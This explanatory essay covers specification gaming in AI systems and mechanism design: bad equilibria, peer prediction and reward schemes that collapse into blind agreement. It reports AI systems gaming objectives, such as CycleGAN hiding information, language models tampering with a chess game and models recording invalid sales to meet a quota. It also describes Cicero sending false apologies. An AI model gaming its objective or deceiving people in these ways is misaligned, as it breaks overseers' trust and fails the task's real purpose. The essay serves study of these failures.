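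Agents that cooperate can also meet a shared objective without doing the intended work. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 case involving CycleGAN, a system in which one network learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and a second learned to turn the maps back into photographs. Part of the system's score depended on how closely the final photograph matched the original. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the first network hid the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, and the second network used it to rebuild the photograph. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph although the map showed plain grey there.

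In the computer game StarCraft II, designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recharged. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemy. After the designers fixed this, the agents found ways to break the simulator.

### Ingenuity or failure?

In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge of the board. People learn to make that type of play on the third or fourth line. The move surprised experts, and some players watching thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game.

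Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 on the same spectrum as the robot arm that flipped a Lego block, and say there is no objective way to distinguish the two. Both programs found an unexpected way to score well. Even the flipped block is a good sign for researchers who only want to know how well a learning algorithm optimises, but it is a failure for someone who wants the blocks stacked.

A Go player's only task is to win within the rules, so AlphaGo's Move 37 met the purpose of the game. Human players studied AlphaGo's style and improved. Professional poker players similarly copied the program Libratus, which sometimes bet many times the amount already in the pot. In Traveller, by contrast, the organisers banned the winning designs. People's responses to a solution are therefore useful evidence of whether it met the purpose of the game.

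That evidence has limits, because the people who can change the rules may not be the ones who lose. Sellers who profit from a high price, for example, have no reason to rewrite their pricing programs' instructions. The verdict can also depend on whom we ask. Lenat wanted to win a tournament and did not mind that most of Eurisko's discoveries were useless for real naval design, while the organisers wanted an event people would enjoy entering.

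Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is a harder case. Players negotiate in private before moving their armies, and Meta trained Cicero to send only messages that matched its plans. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, as saying that when it planned to act against another player, a second filter rejected the honest message because it would have given the plan away, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round, he said, it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time.

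This usually worked if Cicero did not try it twice on the same person. Its silence did not break the rule about plans, and experienced players also hold back information. The apology was false, but it was about the past, so a check on plans would not catch it. Anyone who wanted Cicero to be honest in general would call this a failure, though a Diplomacy coach might call it good play.

### How common is it?

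Cases like these show what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Krakovna's list had around 60 examples by 2020, taken from earlier lists and from submissions. Neither the list nor *AI Finds A Way* includes the number of systems that behaved as intended. People are also more likely to report surprising or funny behaviour, and exploits that nobody noticed won't appear in either collection, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest.

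The collections also overlap. Both include a boat that circled hitting targets instead of finishing a race, and Krakovna co-wrote both. Dharna and colleagues obtained 16 of their 26 accounts directly from the researchers involved, which makes the details more reliable but does not support their conclusion that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its runs and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11%. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

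A single chess setting provides little evidence about other tasks. The 2026 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues covered eight tasks, including three that involved programming. In one of the eight, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an email assistant had to decide whether its user should read a colleague's message recommending a different email assistant. A third required code that passed a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer.

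Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase across the pairs was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings and so had fewer chances to game them.

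Letting models reason more had a weaker effect. All six models gamed the specification more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

Changing the wording of the instructions helped more in some settings than in others. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented answers in a data-entry task fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Forbidding the exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting, but made less difference when a programming test was wrong. Designers can forbid only the exploits they have thought of, and the Traveller organisers were still finding new ones in their second year.

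The researchers measured these rates in situations they built to offer a tempting shortcut, so the rates do not show how often models game ordinary tasks. The models tested are also older than the best current ones. In all eight settings, a single model faced a task or simulated people, so the study cannot show whether several models would find more loopholes together or stop each other from using them.

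## Why can a carefully designed mechanism still have a bad equilibrium?

The Traveller organisers wrote their rules first and then found out which fleets would win. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, the designer instead starts with an intended outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. This is hard because the players usually have information the designer needs, and they may gain by hiding it.

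Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, his Nobel lecture, gives the example of an authority that must choose one source of energy for two consumers. Alice cares mostly about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings depend on whether they are thinking mainly of the present (state 1) or the future (state 2):

| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
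| **Best** | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| **Second** | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| **Third** | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| **Worst** | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants the option that both consumers, Alice and Bob, rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob for the state, follows their reports if they agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they don't. Alice prefers gas in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and is right half the time.

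Maskin's solution in effect changes only what happens when the reports differ:

| | Bob reports state 1 | Bob reports state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports state 1** | oil | coal |
| **Alice reports state 2** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better by reporting state 1 whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. That leaves Alice to choose between oil and nuclear, and she also does better by reporting state 1. In state 2, Alice does better by reporting state 2 whatever Bob does. That leaves Bob to choose between nuclear and gas, and he also does better by reporting state 2. Each state therefore has exactly one equilibrium, and it gives the outcome the authority wanted. Many well-known mechanisms do not achieve this.

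### What the revelation principle promises

A mechanism that asks people for their information is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is in each person's interest. In the strongest version, truth is a best choice whatever the others report. Let θᵢ be what player *i* privately knows, θ₋ᵢ the others' reports, *f* the outcome that the rules choose, and *u*ᵢ player *i*'s payoff. Then, for every possible lie θ′ᵢ,

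**uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ).**

Economists call such a mechanism "strategy-proof". A weaker version requires only that truth is a best choice when everyone else is truthful.

The revelation principle lets designers concentrate on mechanisms in which participants report their information directly. If any mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, a mechanism of this kind can produce the same outcome in an equilibrium where everyone is truthful. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the principle to work from 1973 to 1979.

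To see why, suppose each player reports their information to a machine, which then plays that player's equilibrium strategy from the original mechanism. If a player could gain by lying to the machine, they could have gained in the original mechanism by playing as if their information were different, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

The principle guarantees one good equilibrium but doesn't limit the number of bad ones. The new mechanism may even have bad equilibria that the old one lacked, because it drops every move that nobody used in the good equilibrium, and some of those moves may have prevented the bad outcomes from being equilibria.

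For example, suppose a third consumer, Carol, also knows the state, and the authority follows the majority of the three reports. If everyone is truthful, no single liar can change the result, so truth-telling is an equilibrium, whatever the authority's goal. But everyone reporting the same wrong state is also an equilibrium, because no single truthful report can change the result. Mechanisms that pay people for matching reports, which the next section covers, have a similar weakness.

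Novikov distinguishes partial implementation, in which some equilibrium gives an intended outcome, from full implementation, in which the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the intended ones. He also describes the theory of active systems, a Soviet and Russian research tradition whose researchers by default judge a mechanism by its best equilibrium. They assume that an agent with several equally good actions will choose the one its principal prefers, which they call the "benevolence hypothesis". Where that assumption is unsafe, they judge the mechanism by its worst equilibrium.

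### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed it in 1961, and it is a standard example of a strategy-proof mechanism.

Suppose Ann values a painting at 10 and Ben values it at 2. If Ann wins, she pays Ben's bid, so her own bid affects only whether she wins. A bid of 10 wins when Ben bids less than 10, which earns her a profit, and loses when he bids more, which saves her from paying more than the painting is worth to her. No other bid does better than 10, and each does worse against some bid of Ben's, so truthful bidding is weakly dominant. If both bid truthfully, Ann wins, pays 2 and gains 8.

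Now suppose Ann bids 0 and Ben bids 12. Ben wins, pays nothing and gains 2. Neither can do better by changing their bid alone:

- **Ben** already gets the painting for free. Any other bid above 0 gives him the same result, and a bid of 0 would only create a tie that he might lose.
- **Ann** gets nothing. To win, she would have to outbid Ben and pay 12 for something worth 10 to her, a loss of 2. If she tied with him at 12, she would risk the same loss. Any lower bid still loses.

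This is a Nash equilibrium in which the wrong bidder wins and the seller gets nothing. The painting goes to Ben, who values it at 2, instead of the bidder who values it at 10, so the ratio of the best outcome's value to this one's is 5. If Ben valued the painting at one cent, the ratio would be 1,000.

Both bids are weakly dominated. If Ann bid 5, Ben's bid of 12 would make him pay 5 for a painting worth 2 to him. His bid is safe only because Ann bids 0, and she loses nothing by bidding 0 only because he bids 12.

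*Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (2026) proves that, depending on what the bidders know, the auction can have an equilibrium in which the outcome is as inefficient as possible and no bidder gains anything. This would happen to Ann and Ben if Ann bid 2 instead of 0, because Ben would still win but would pay exactly what the painting is worth to him.

### Ruling out every bad equilibrium

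In the 1970s, Maskin asked which goals a designer can achieve in every Nash equilibrium. His answer depends on a property now called Maskin monotonicity. It requires that if an outcome is the intended one in some state, and nobody ranks it lower relative to any other outcome in a second state, then it is also the intended outcome in the second state.

The authority's goal in the energy example has this property. Oil is the right choice in state 1 but not in state 2, and the property allows this change because Alice ranks oil above coal and nuclear in state 1 but below them in state 2.

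Maskin then alters the example. In both states, Bob now ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas. Alice ranks gas first and oil second in both states. Only her last two choices differ, with coal above nuclear in state 1 and nuclear above coal in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2.

No mechanism can achieve this in every equilibrium. Any mechanism that works must have an equilibrium in state 1 that leads to oil. Bob's preferences are the same in state 2, so he still has no reason to deviate. Alice would deviate only to get gas, the one option she prefers to oil. But she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so if she could get it by deviating, the strategies would not have been an equilibrium there. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium in state 2, where they lead to oil instead of nuclear.

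The argument works for any goal that lacks this property. Maskin also proved a partial converse, that with at least three people, for any monotonic goal that also satisfies "no veto power", some mechanism achieves the goal in all its equilibria. No veto power means that an outcome must count as acceptable if everyone except possibly one person ranks it first. This condition holds automatically when people are dividing goods that each wants more of, because no two of them can agree on the best division. A third person helps because conflicting reports from only two people don't show which of them deviated.

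The usual proof builds a mechanism in which everyone reports the state, requests an outcome and names a whole number:

1. If all the reports agree, the rules choose the intended outcome for that state.
2. If exactly one person disagrees, that person gets the outcome they requested, but only if the state the others reported implies that they would not gain from it.
3. In all other cases, whoever named the highest number gets the outcome they requested.

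Suppose everyone reports the same false state and this leads to the wrong outcome. By monotonicity, someone actually prefers another outcome to this one, but would not if the reported state were true. That person can disagree, request the other outcome and get it, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

The third rule deals with disagreements. If two players want different outcomes, each can gain by naming a higher number than the other, so there is no equilibrium. An equilibrium with disagreement is possible only if all but at most one of the players already have their favourite outcome, and under the no-veto-power condition, that outcome is acceptable.

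Jackson objected to such "tail-chasing" devices in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992). The highest-number rule removes bad equilibria by leaving players without a best reply, so the theory doesn't predict what they would do in that situation. Two programs following the rule could keep naming larger numbers forever.

Jackson showed that designers who may use any mechanism can achieve practically any goal, even if they can count on players only to avoid dominated strategies. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* shows that, without these devices, a goal that names a single outcome for each state is achievable in this sense only if it is strategy-proof. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux note that, in general settings, the proofs that monotonicity is sufficient for Nash equilibrium also rely on integer games or similar constructions.

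### Mechanisms with several stages

Many ordinary goals are not monotonic. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is of high quality, worth 14 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 10, but a court cannot verify the quality. The goal is for the buyer to pay 14 for high quality and 10 for low. But the seller's preferences are the same in both cases, and buying at 10 is at least as attractive to the buyer when the quality is high. A monotonic goal would therefore have to set the price at 10 in both cases.

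In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that designers can get around this limit by having players move in stages, provided that nobody makes threats they would not carry out. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the idea with this procedure:

1. The buyer announces the quality. If it is "high", the buyer pays 14 and the procedure ends.
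2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can accept a price of 10 or challenge the announcement.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and gets an offer to buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the fine and the price. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the quality is high and the buyer says "low". After a challenge, the buyer has already paid the fine, so accepting the offer adds 14 − 6 = 8, while refusing adds 7 on average. The buyer therefore accepts, and the seller gets 9 + 6 = 15. This is more than 10, so the seller challenges. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while an honest buyer would have had 14 − 14 = 0.

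If the quality really is low, the buyer would refuse the offer, because accepting adds only 4 and refusing adds 5. A challenge would then leave the seller with 5 − 9 = −4, so the seller does not challenge. Honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in both cases.

The mechanism still has a bad Nash equilibrium, as Maskin's theorem implies. In it, the buyer always says "low" and threatens to refuse the offer that follows any challenge, so the seller never challenges. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because a buyer with a high-quality good would not carry out the threat.

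Aghion and colleagues then assume that the buyer and seller each receive a signal of the quality that is almost always right. This small doubt can destroy the honest equilibrium. If the buyer always tells the truth and has a much more accurate signal than the seller, a seller who saw "high" and hears "low" will conclude that her signal was wrong, so she won't challenge the buyer's report. But then a buyer who saw "high" can save money by saying "low".

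Tiny doubts can also make the bad equilibrium credible. Suppose the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, one consistent interpretation would be that she did so by mistake after seeing a low signal. If the buyer believes this, and that two conflicting signals usually mean low quality, refusing the offer makes sense. The seller expects the refusal, so she does not challenge, and the buyer gains about 4 whenever the quality is high.

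Aghion and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and moves, any staged mechanism that achieves a non-monotonic goal under full knowledge has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small uncertainty. The players' strategies in that equilibrium are reasonable at every stage, given beliefs that fit those strategies.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) replies that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and considers only uncertainty consistent with this. Under this restriction, the buyer in the example who is certain that the good is worth 14 would accept it for 6, so the seller could safely challenge and the bad equilibrium would disappear. But full honesty would still fail, because a seller who expected the buyer to be honest would believe a report of "low" despite her own signal, and so the buyer could lie.

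People also have trouble with these mechanisms when everyone knows the good's value. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) tested Moore and Repullo's procedure in a laboratory under that condition and found that it failed to elicit the truth in a substantial number of cases.

### Do people play the bad equilibria?

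A bad equilibrium does no harm if nobody ever plays it. The simplest way to exclude the bids of 0 and 12 is to assume that people never use weakly dominated strategies, but experiments contradict this assumption. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, make the milder assumption that a player uses one action more often than another only if the first has a higher expected payoff, given what the others do. They call a Nash equilibrium "empirical" if behaviour of this kind can come arbitrarily close to it.

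Suppose two people each own a house and prefer the other's. Each names a house. They swap if both name the other person's house, and otherwise keep their own. Naming the house you prefer is weakly dominant, but both people naming their own house is also an equilibrium, because neither can bring about a swap alone. This second equilibrium is not an empirical equilibrium, which is one that can be approached by behaviour in which people choose an action at least as often as any other that does no better. Naming the other person's house is never worse than naming your own, so under this assumption each person does it at least half the time, and their behaviour cannot approach an equilibrium in which they never do it.

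The bids of 0 and 12 fail the same test. Suppose bids are whole numbers from 0 to 12. Ann must bid her true value of 10 at least as often as any other number, so she bids it at least 1 time in 13. If Ben bids 12, he then sometimes wins at a price of 10 and loses 8. A bid of 2 avoids that loss and does at least as well against all of Ann's other bids, so 12 is no longer a best reply.

*Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, uses an equivalent definition for games in which players may not know each other's values. Under this definition, no equilibrium of the second-price auction gives the item to the wrong bidder, but some equilibria still have bad prices. Suppose one bidder values the item at 3 and the other at 2, and both know this. In one equilibrium, the first bids 3, and the second, who expects to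 lose, bids 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller then gets 1.5 on average instead of 2.

This equilibrium survives because the losing bidder can change the price without affecting their own payoff. Economists call a rule that allows this "bossy". Velez and Brown study mechanisms that ask people directly for their preferences. They prove that such a mechanism gives the intended outcome in every equilibrium of this kind, whatever people know about each other, if and only if its rule is strategy-proof and not bossy. The house swap meets both conditions, but the second-price auction is bossy.

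However, the auction passes if every bidder considers every combination of the others' values possible. A losing bidder who lowers the bid might then miss a bargain, and one who raises it might pay too much. A little uncertainty helps the auction, though it hurt the staged mechanisms. If the uncertainty is very small, lying barely lowers a bidder's expected payoff, so the guarantee may apply only to behaviour extremely close to equilibrium.

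Data from a 2007 experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues fit this pattern. Bidders took part in second-price auctions with the same sets of values, either knowing only their own value or knowing everyone's. Velez and Brown's analysis of the data gives these results:

| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
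| Average price (average second-highest value: 56.5) | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Auctions where the price equals the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Winner's value as a share of the highest value | 98% | 95% |

The item nearly always went to someone who valued it highly, so these bidders were not playing anything like 0 and 12. When bidders knew all the values, losing bidders pushed prices too high, which benefited the seller at the winners' expense. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the losers' bidding to spite.

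Empirical equilibrium assumes that behaviour gets close to some equilibrium, but it does not always select the good one. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, two players each choose option 1, 2 or 3. Each gets 1 if both choose option 1, and 0 for any other combination of options 1 and 2. If either player chooses option 3, both lose 7, or 7 + *c* if the other player chose option 1.

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose option 2, although each then gets 0 instead of 1. This equilibrium is not empirical if *c* is one cent, but it is if *c* is $100,000. Option 1 is then worth trying only if the other player chooses it at least 100,000 times as often as option 3. A severe penalty can therefore keep players in a bad equilibrium even if the combination that triggers it almost never occurs.

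One could instead require a strategy-proof mechanism to have no bad equilibria, but few rules meet this standard. Velez and Brown cite earlier proofs that, in a market for exchanging houses, the only efficient rules that meet it have people choose one after another, in an order that may depend on earlier choices. When each voter has a favourite point on a line and prefers outcomes closer to it, the only such rules give one voter control of the result. Choosing the median vote would be much fairer, and it passes the empirical test.

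### Players that learn from regret

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) starts from a particular way of learning, regret minimisation, whereas empirical equilibrium leaves open how players get near an equilibrium. Under regret minimisation, a player works out how much better another move would have done in past rounds in place of the one it used, and shifts towards the better moves.

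In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that if all players learn by a simple rule of this kind, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves can depend on a shared signal, and nobody gains by disobeying the signal if the others follow it. In the game of chicken, a traffic light can serve as this signal, with red for the driver who should give way and green for the one who should go.

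Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so requiring all correlated equilibria to be good is at least as demanding as Maskin's requirement. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless prove that, in their setting, a designer can achieve a goal in every correlated equilibrium if and only if the goal satisfies the same condition, monotonicity. Their mechanism needs no integer game.

In their mechanism, players report the state and can use their reports to challenge other players' reports. A challenge changes the outcome, and the challenger prefers the new outcome only if the original report misstated the challenger's preferences. The player who made the false report pays a fine larger than anything they could gain from a different outcome. In equilibrium, nobody makes a false report that changes the outcome, nobody challenges and nobody pays a fine. In simulations, buyers and sellers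 who minimised regret reached the intended trades without knowing each other's preferences.

The proof assumes a finite number of possible states, players who all know the true state, and a designer who can use lotteries and impose fines. It also applies only to monotonic goals, so it does not cover the buyer and seller whose price should depend on quality. The link to learning depends on how the players learn. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem applies only to agents that minimise regret, and a language model following written instructions may not do so.

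### Two spectrum sales

Governments have tested mechanisms on a large scale by selling rights to radio frequencies. New Zealand used sealed-bid second-price auctions in its 1990 sales. Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*, a government history, calls these early sales "tenders" and dates the country's first auction to 1996, but only the pricing rule matters here.

The economist John McMillan reported in 1994 that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid the second-highest bid, NZ$6. Another firm bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The government had set no minimum price. It also published the bids, so anyone could compare what the winners had offered with what they paid. For example, the Ministry of Commerce's notice *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists every bid for one set of rights.

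These prices do not show that anyone played a bad equilibrium. If only one bidder seriously wants a licence, truthful bidding also gives a price near zero, and the licence goes to the right firm. The auction may therefore have worked as designed but raised less money than the public expected. The results were less embarrassing where there was more competition. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that prices for cellular rights were very similar to those in later American auctions, after adjusting for population.

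New Zealand also went beyond the theory by selling similar licences in separate auctions at the same time. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant for a single item, but a firm that needs only one of several similar licences has no such simple strategy. It could win too many if it bids its full value on all of them, or none if it bids on only one.

In 1999, Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum for GSM mobile phones in an auction with open, rising bids. Any new bid on a block had to be at least 10% above the current one. The economist Paul Klemperer describes how the phone company Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Its only serious rival, T-Mobile, bid less in the first round.

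A 10% raise on 18.18 comes to 20.00. T-Mobile took Mannesmann's first bids as an offer to split the spectrum, with each firm paying 20 million. It bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds. One of its managers later confirmed this interpretation but said there had been no agreement.

Neither firm had much reason to break the arrangement. If T-Mobile had bid for a sixth block, Mannesmann could have retaliated by bidding on T-Mobile's five, and both would have paid more. Firms that meet in many auctions or markets have further ways to punish each other, but a single auction was enough to sustain this arrangement because it had several rounds and everyone could see the bids. The designers had intended the 10% rule to keep the bidding moving, and Mannesmann used it to show T-Mobile what to bid. An equal split may have been a sensible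 use of the spectrum, but the government sold all ten blocks with almost no competition on price.

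## What happens when agents are rewarded for agreeing with one another?

A designer who wants honest judgements, such as essay grades or restaurant ratings, often cannot check them. Checking every grade, for example, would take as much work as grading the essays. One answer is to reward people when their reports match, which researchers call output agreement. The ESP game, in which players labelled images online, used this rule, and so did the editor in the first section whose two reviewers accepted every paper unread.

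Suppose essays are equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two graders judges an essay correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both report honestly, they match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which is 68% of the time. If each grader earns one point per match, each averages 0.68 points per essay. Honesty is an equilibrium, because a grader who thinks an essay is good expects an honest partner to agree with probability 0.68.

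If both agents always say "good", they match every time and earn 1 point each without reading anything. This is also an equilibrium. The reports carry no information, as in a babbling equilibrium in cheap talk, but here the agents score higher than they would in the informative equilibrium.

### Paying for predictions

When one answer is much more common than the other, honest reporting may not be an equilibrium under output agreement. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should suspect low quality, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A buyer who earns points only for matching will therefore report a good experience.

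Their alternative, peer prediction, pays each buyer for how well their report predicts someone else's. The designer works out what a report implies about another buyer's experience. A report of "good" implies a 71% chance that the other buyer also reports "good", and a report of "bad" implies a 54% chance. Under one version, the payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the other buyer's actual report. If the other buyer is honest, someone with a bad experience expects

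**honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69**

**false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.**

The designer can add a constant to make the payments positive, or scale them up to compensate agents for their effort, without changing which report is best.

Peer prediction guarantees that honesty is each person's best choice if the others are honest. The guarantee assumes that the designer knows how common and how reliable the different experiences are, that the raters share these beliefs, and that they care only about their average payment. It does not rule out other equilibria. In the essay example, honest graders average −0.63 under the logarithmic rule, while graders who always say "good" score higher, at ln 0.68, or −0.39.

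A better formula cannot fix this for a single essay. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two agents who each choose between two reports on one task. They proved that if a mechanism asks only for those reports and makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium with higher payoffs.

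### Subtracting blind agreement

With several essays, the designer can tell whether graders agree because they read them. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a rule that gives a grader one point for matching a partner on the same essay, then subtracts a point if the grader's report on a second essay matches the partner's report on a third. Honest graders match 68% of the time on the same essay and 50% of the time on unrelated essays, so they average 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Graders who always say "good" get 1 − 1 = 0, and graders who toss a coin, even a weighted one, also average 0.

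Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that it is an equilibrium for graders to work hard and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium gives any grader a higher reward. This holds even if graders differ in skill and vary their strategy from task to task. They assumed that there are only two possible answers, that graders who make an effort are right at least as often as if they had guessed, and that graders do not know who their partners are.

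Honest graders also earn less when nearly all the essays are alike. If 95% are good, honest graders average only 0.034, so the designer would have to multiply the payments by about five to give the same reward for reading.

The mechanism does not guarantee honest effort, because blind agreement is still an equilibrium. A grader whose partner always says "good" earns 0 on average whatever they do, so they have no reason to read. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if every task has even a small chance of including a trusted grader who reports honestly and does better than guessing.

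Their payment can fail when there are more than two grades. On a scale from one to five, if one grader gives an essay a one, the partner is more likely to give it a one or a two. Both can then earn more by reporting "one" whenever they think the grade is one or two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 student assessments on 104 questions in online courses. The condition that rules out merging grades in this way held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more.

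They therefore count two different grades as a match if the pair occurs more often than chance would predict. For grades *i* and *j*, the test is whether

**Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)**

is positive, where P(i, j) is the probability that the two graders see *i* and *j*. The designer again subtracts the matches between unrelated essays. Honest graders then earn the sum of all the positive Δs, which in the two-grade example is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, as before. No strategy pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the essays pays less. Some informative strategies may tie with honesty, such as using "ape" and "monkey" interchangeably when labelling photographs. The designer must know which pairs of grades go together, or estimate this from reports on many tasks.

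All these payments reward graders for agreeing on anything they both see, even if it is unrelated to quality. Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and both graders say "good" only for long essays. Their grades always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones. The table shows the average payment to each grader.

| Payment rule | Both honest | Both always say "good" | Both go by length |
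|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer prediction (logarithmic) | −0.63 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |

Checking some reports against the truth would help. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) describes a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. The scheme rewards students at the top for matching trusted grades and uses peer prediction to reward those below. If the rewards at the top are large enough, honesty is the only equilibrium.

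### Do people find the uninformative equilibria?

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction on nearly 2,000 people recruited online. In each round, every player in a small group secretly received either an M&M or a gummy bear from the same house. The house was equally likely to be one that gave out M&Ms 20% of the time or 70% of the time. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had received, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of past claims.

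In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Honest reporting paid $0.91 on average, everyone claiming gummy bears paid $1.20, and everyone claiming M&Ms paid $1.50. The share of groups in the M&M equilibrium rose from 8% to about 46%, and only 5% ended in the honest one. When both uninformative equilibria paid $1.50, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

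Gao and colleagues then tried two payment rules for groups of four. The first rule removed the equilibrium in which everyone made the same claim. The second kept that equilibrium but paid only $0.15 for it, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Few groups settled on identical claims, but no group reached the honest equilibrium under either rule. Many players seemed to choose almost at random under the first rule, perhaps because it was hard to understand.

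Others played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. Peer prediction therefore seems to have made people less honest. But telling the truth in this game took no effort, since players only had to name the sweet in front of them, whereas a grader on flat pay might not read the essays. The experiment also tested rules for a single task, not the later payment rules that subtract blind agreement.

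The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that Gao and colleagues had people play repeatedly, unlike in the original design of peer prediction. Repeated play gave them time to find the high-paying claims. On the online polling platform *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014), peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem, and suggest that the large number of possible answers made it harder to coordinate on one.

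### Training language models with peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models whose answers a human or a weaker model cannot reliably check. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the improvement in the prediction:

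**log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)**

Here the source is the model being scored, and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. An uninformative answer from the source leaves the expert's prediction unchanged and scores 0, just as blind agreement scores 0 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and trained it to prefer answers that scored high under peer prediction to those that scored low. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters. The usual alternative, having one model judge another's answers directly, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked with an expert more than 100 times smaller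 than the models it scored.

In theory, honesty is again an equilibrium, and no equilibrium gives a higher reward. The basic proof assumes that all the models have the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related. A second proof relaxes this assumption but requires many models and experts with representative beliefs. Even then, the method rewards models for reporting what they believe, so they could still score well by reporting a misconception they all share.

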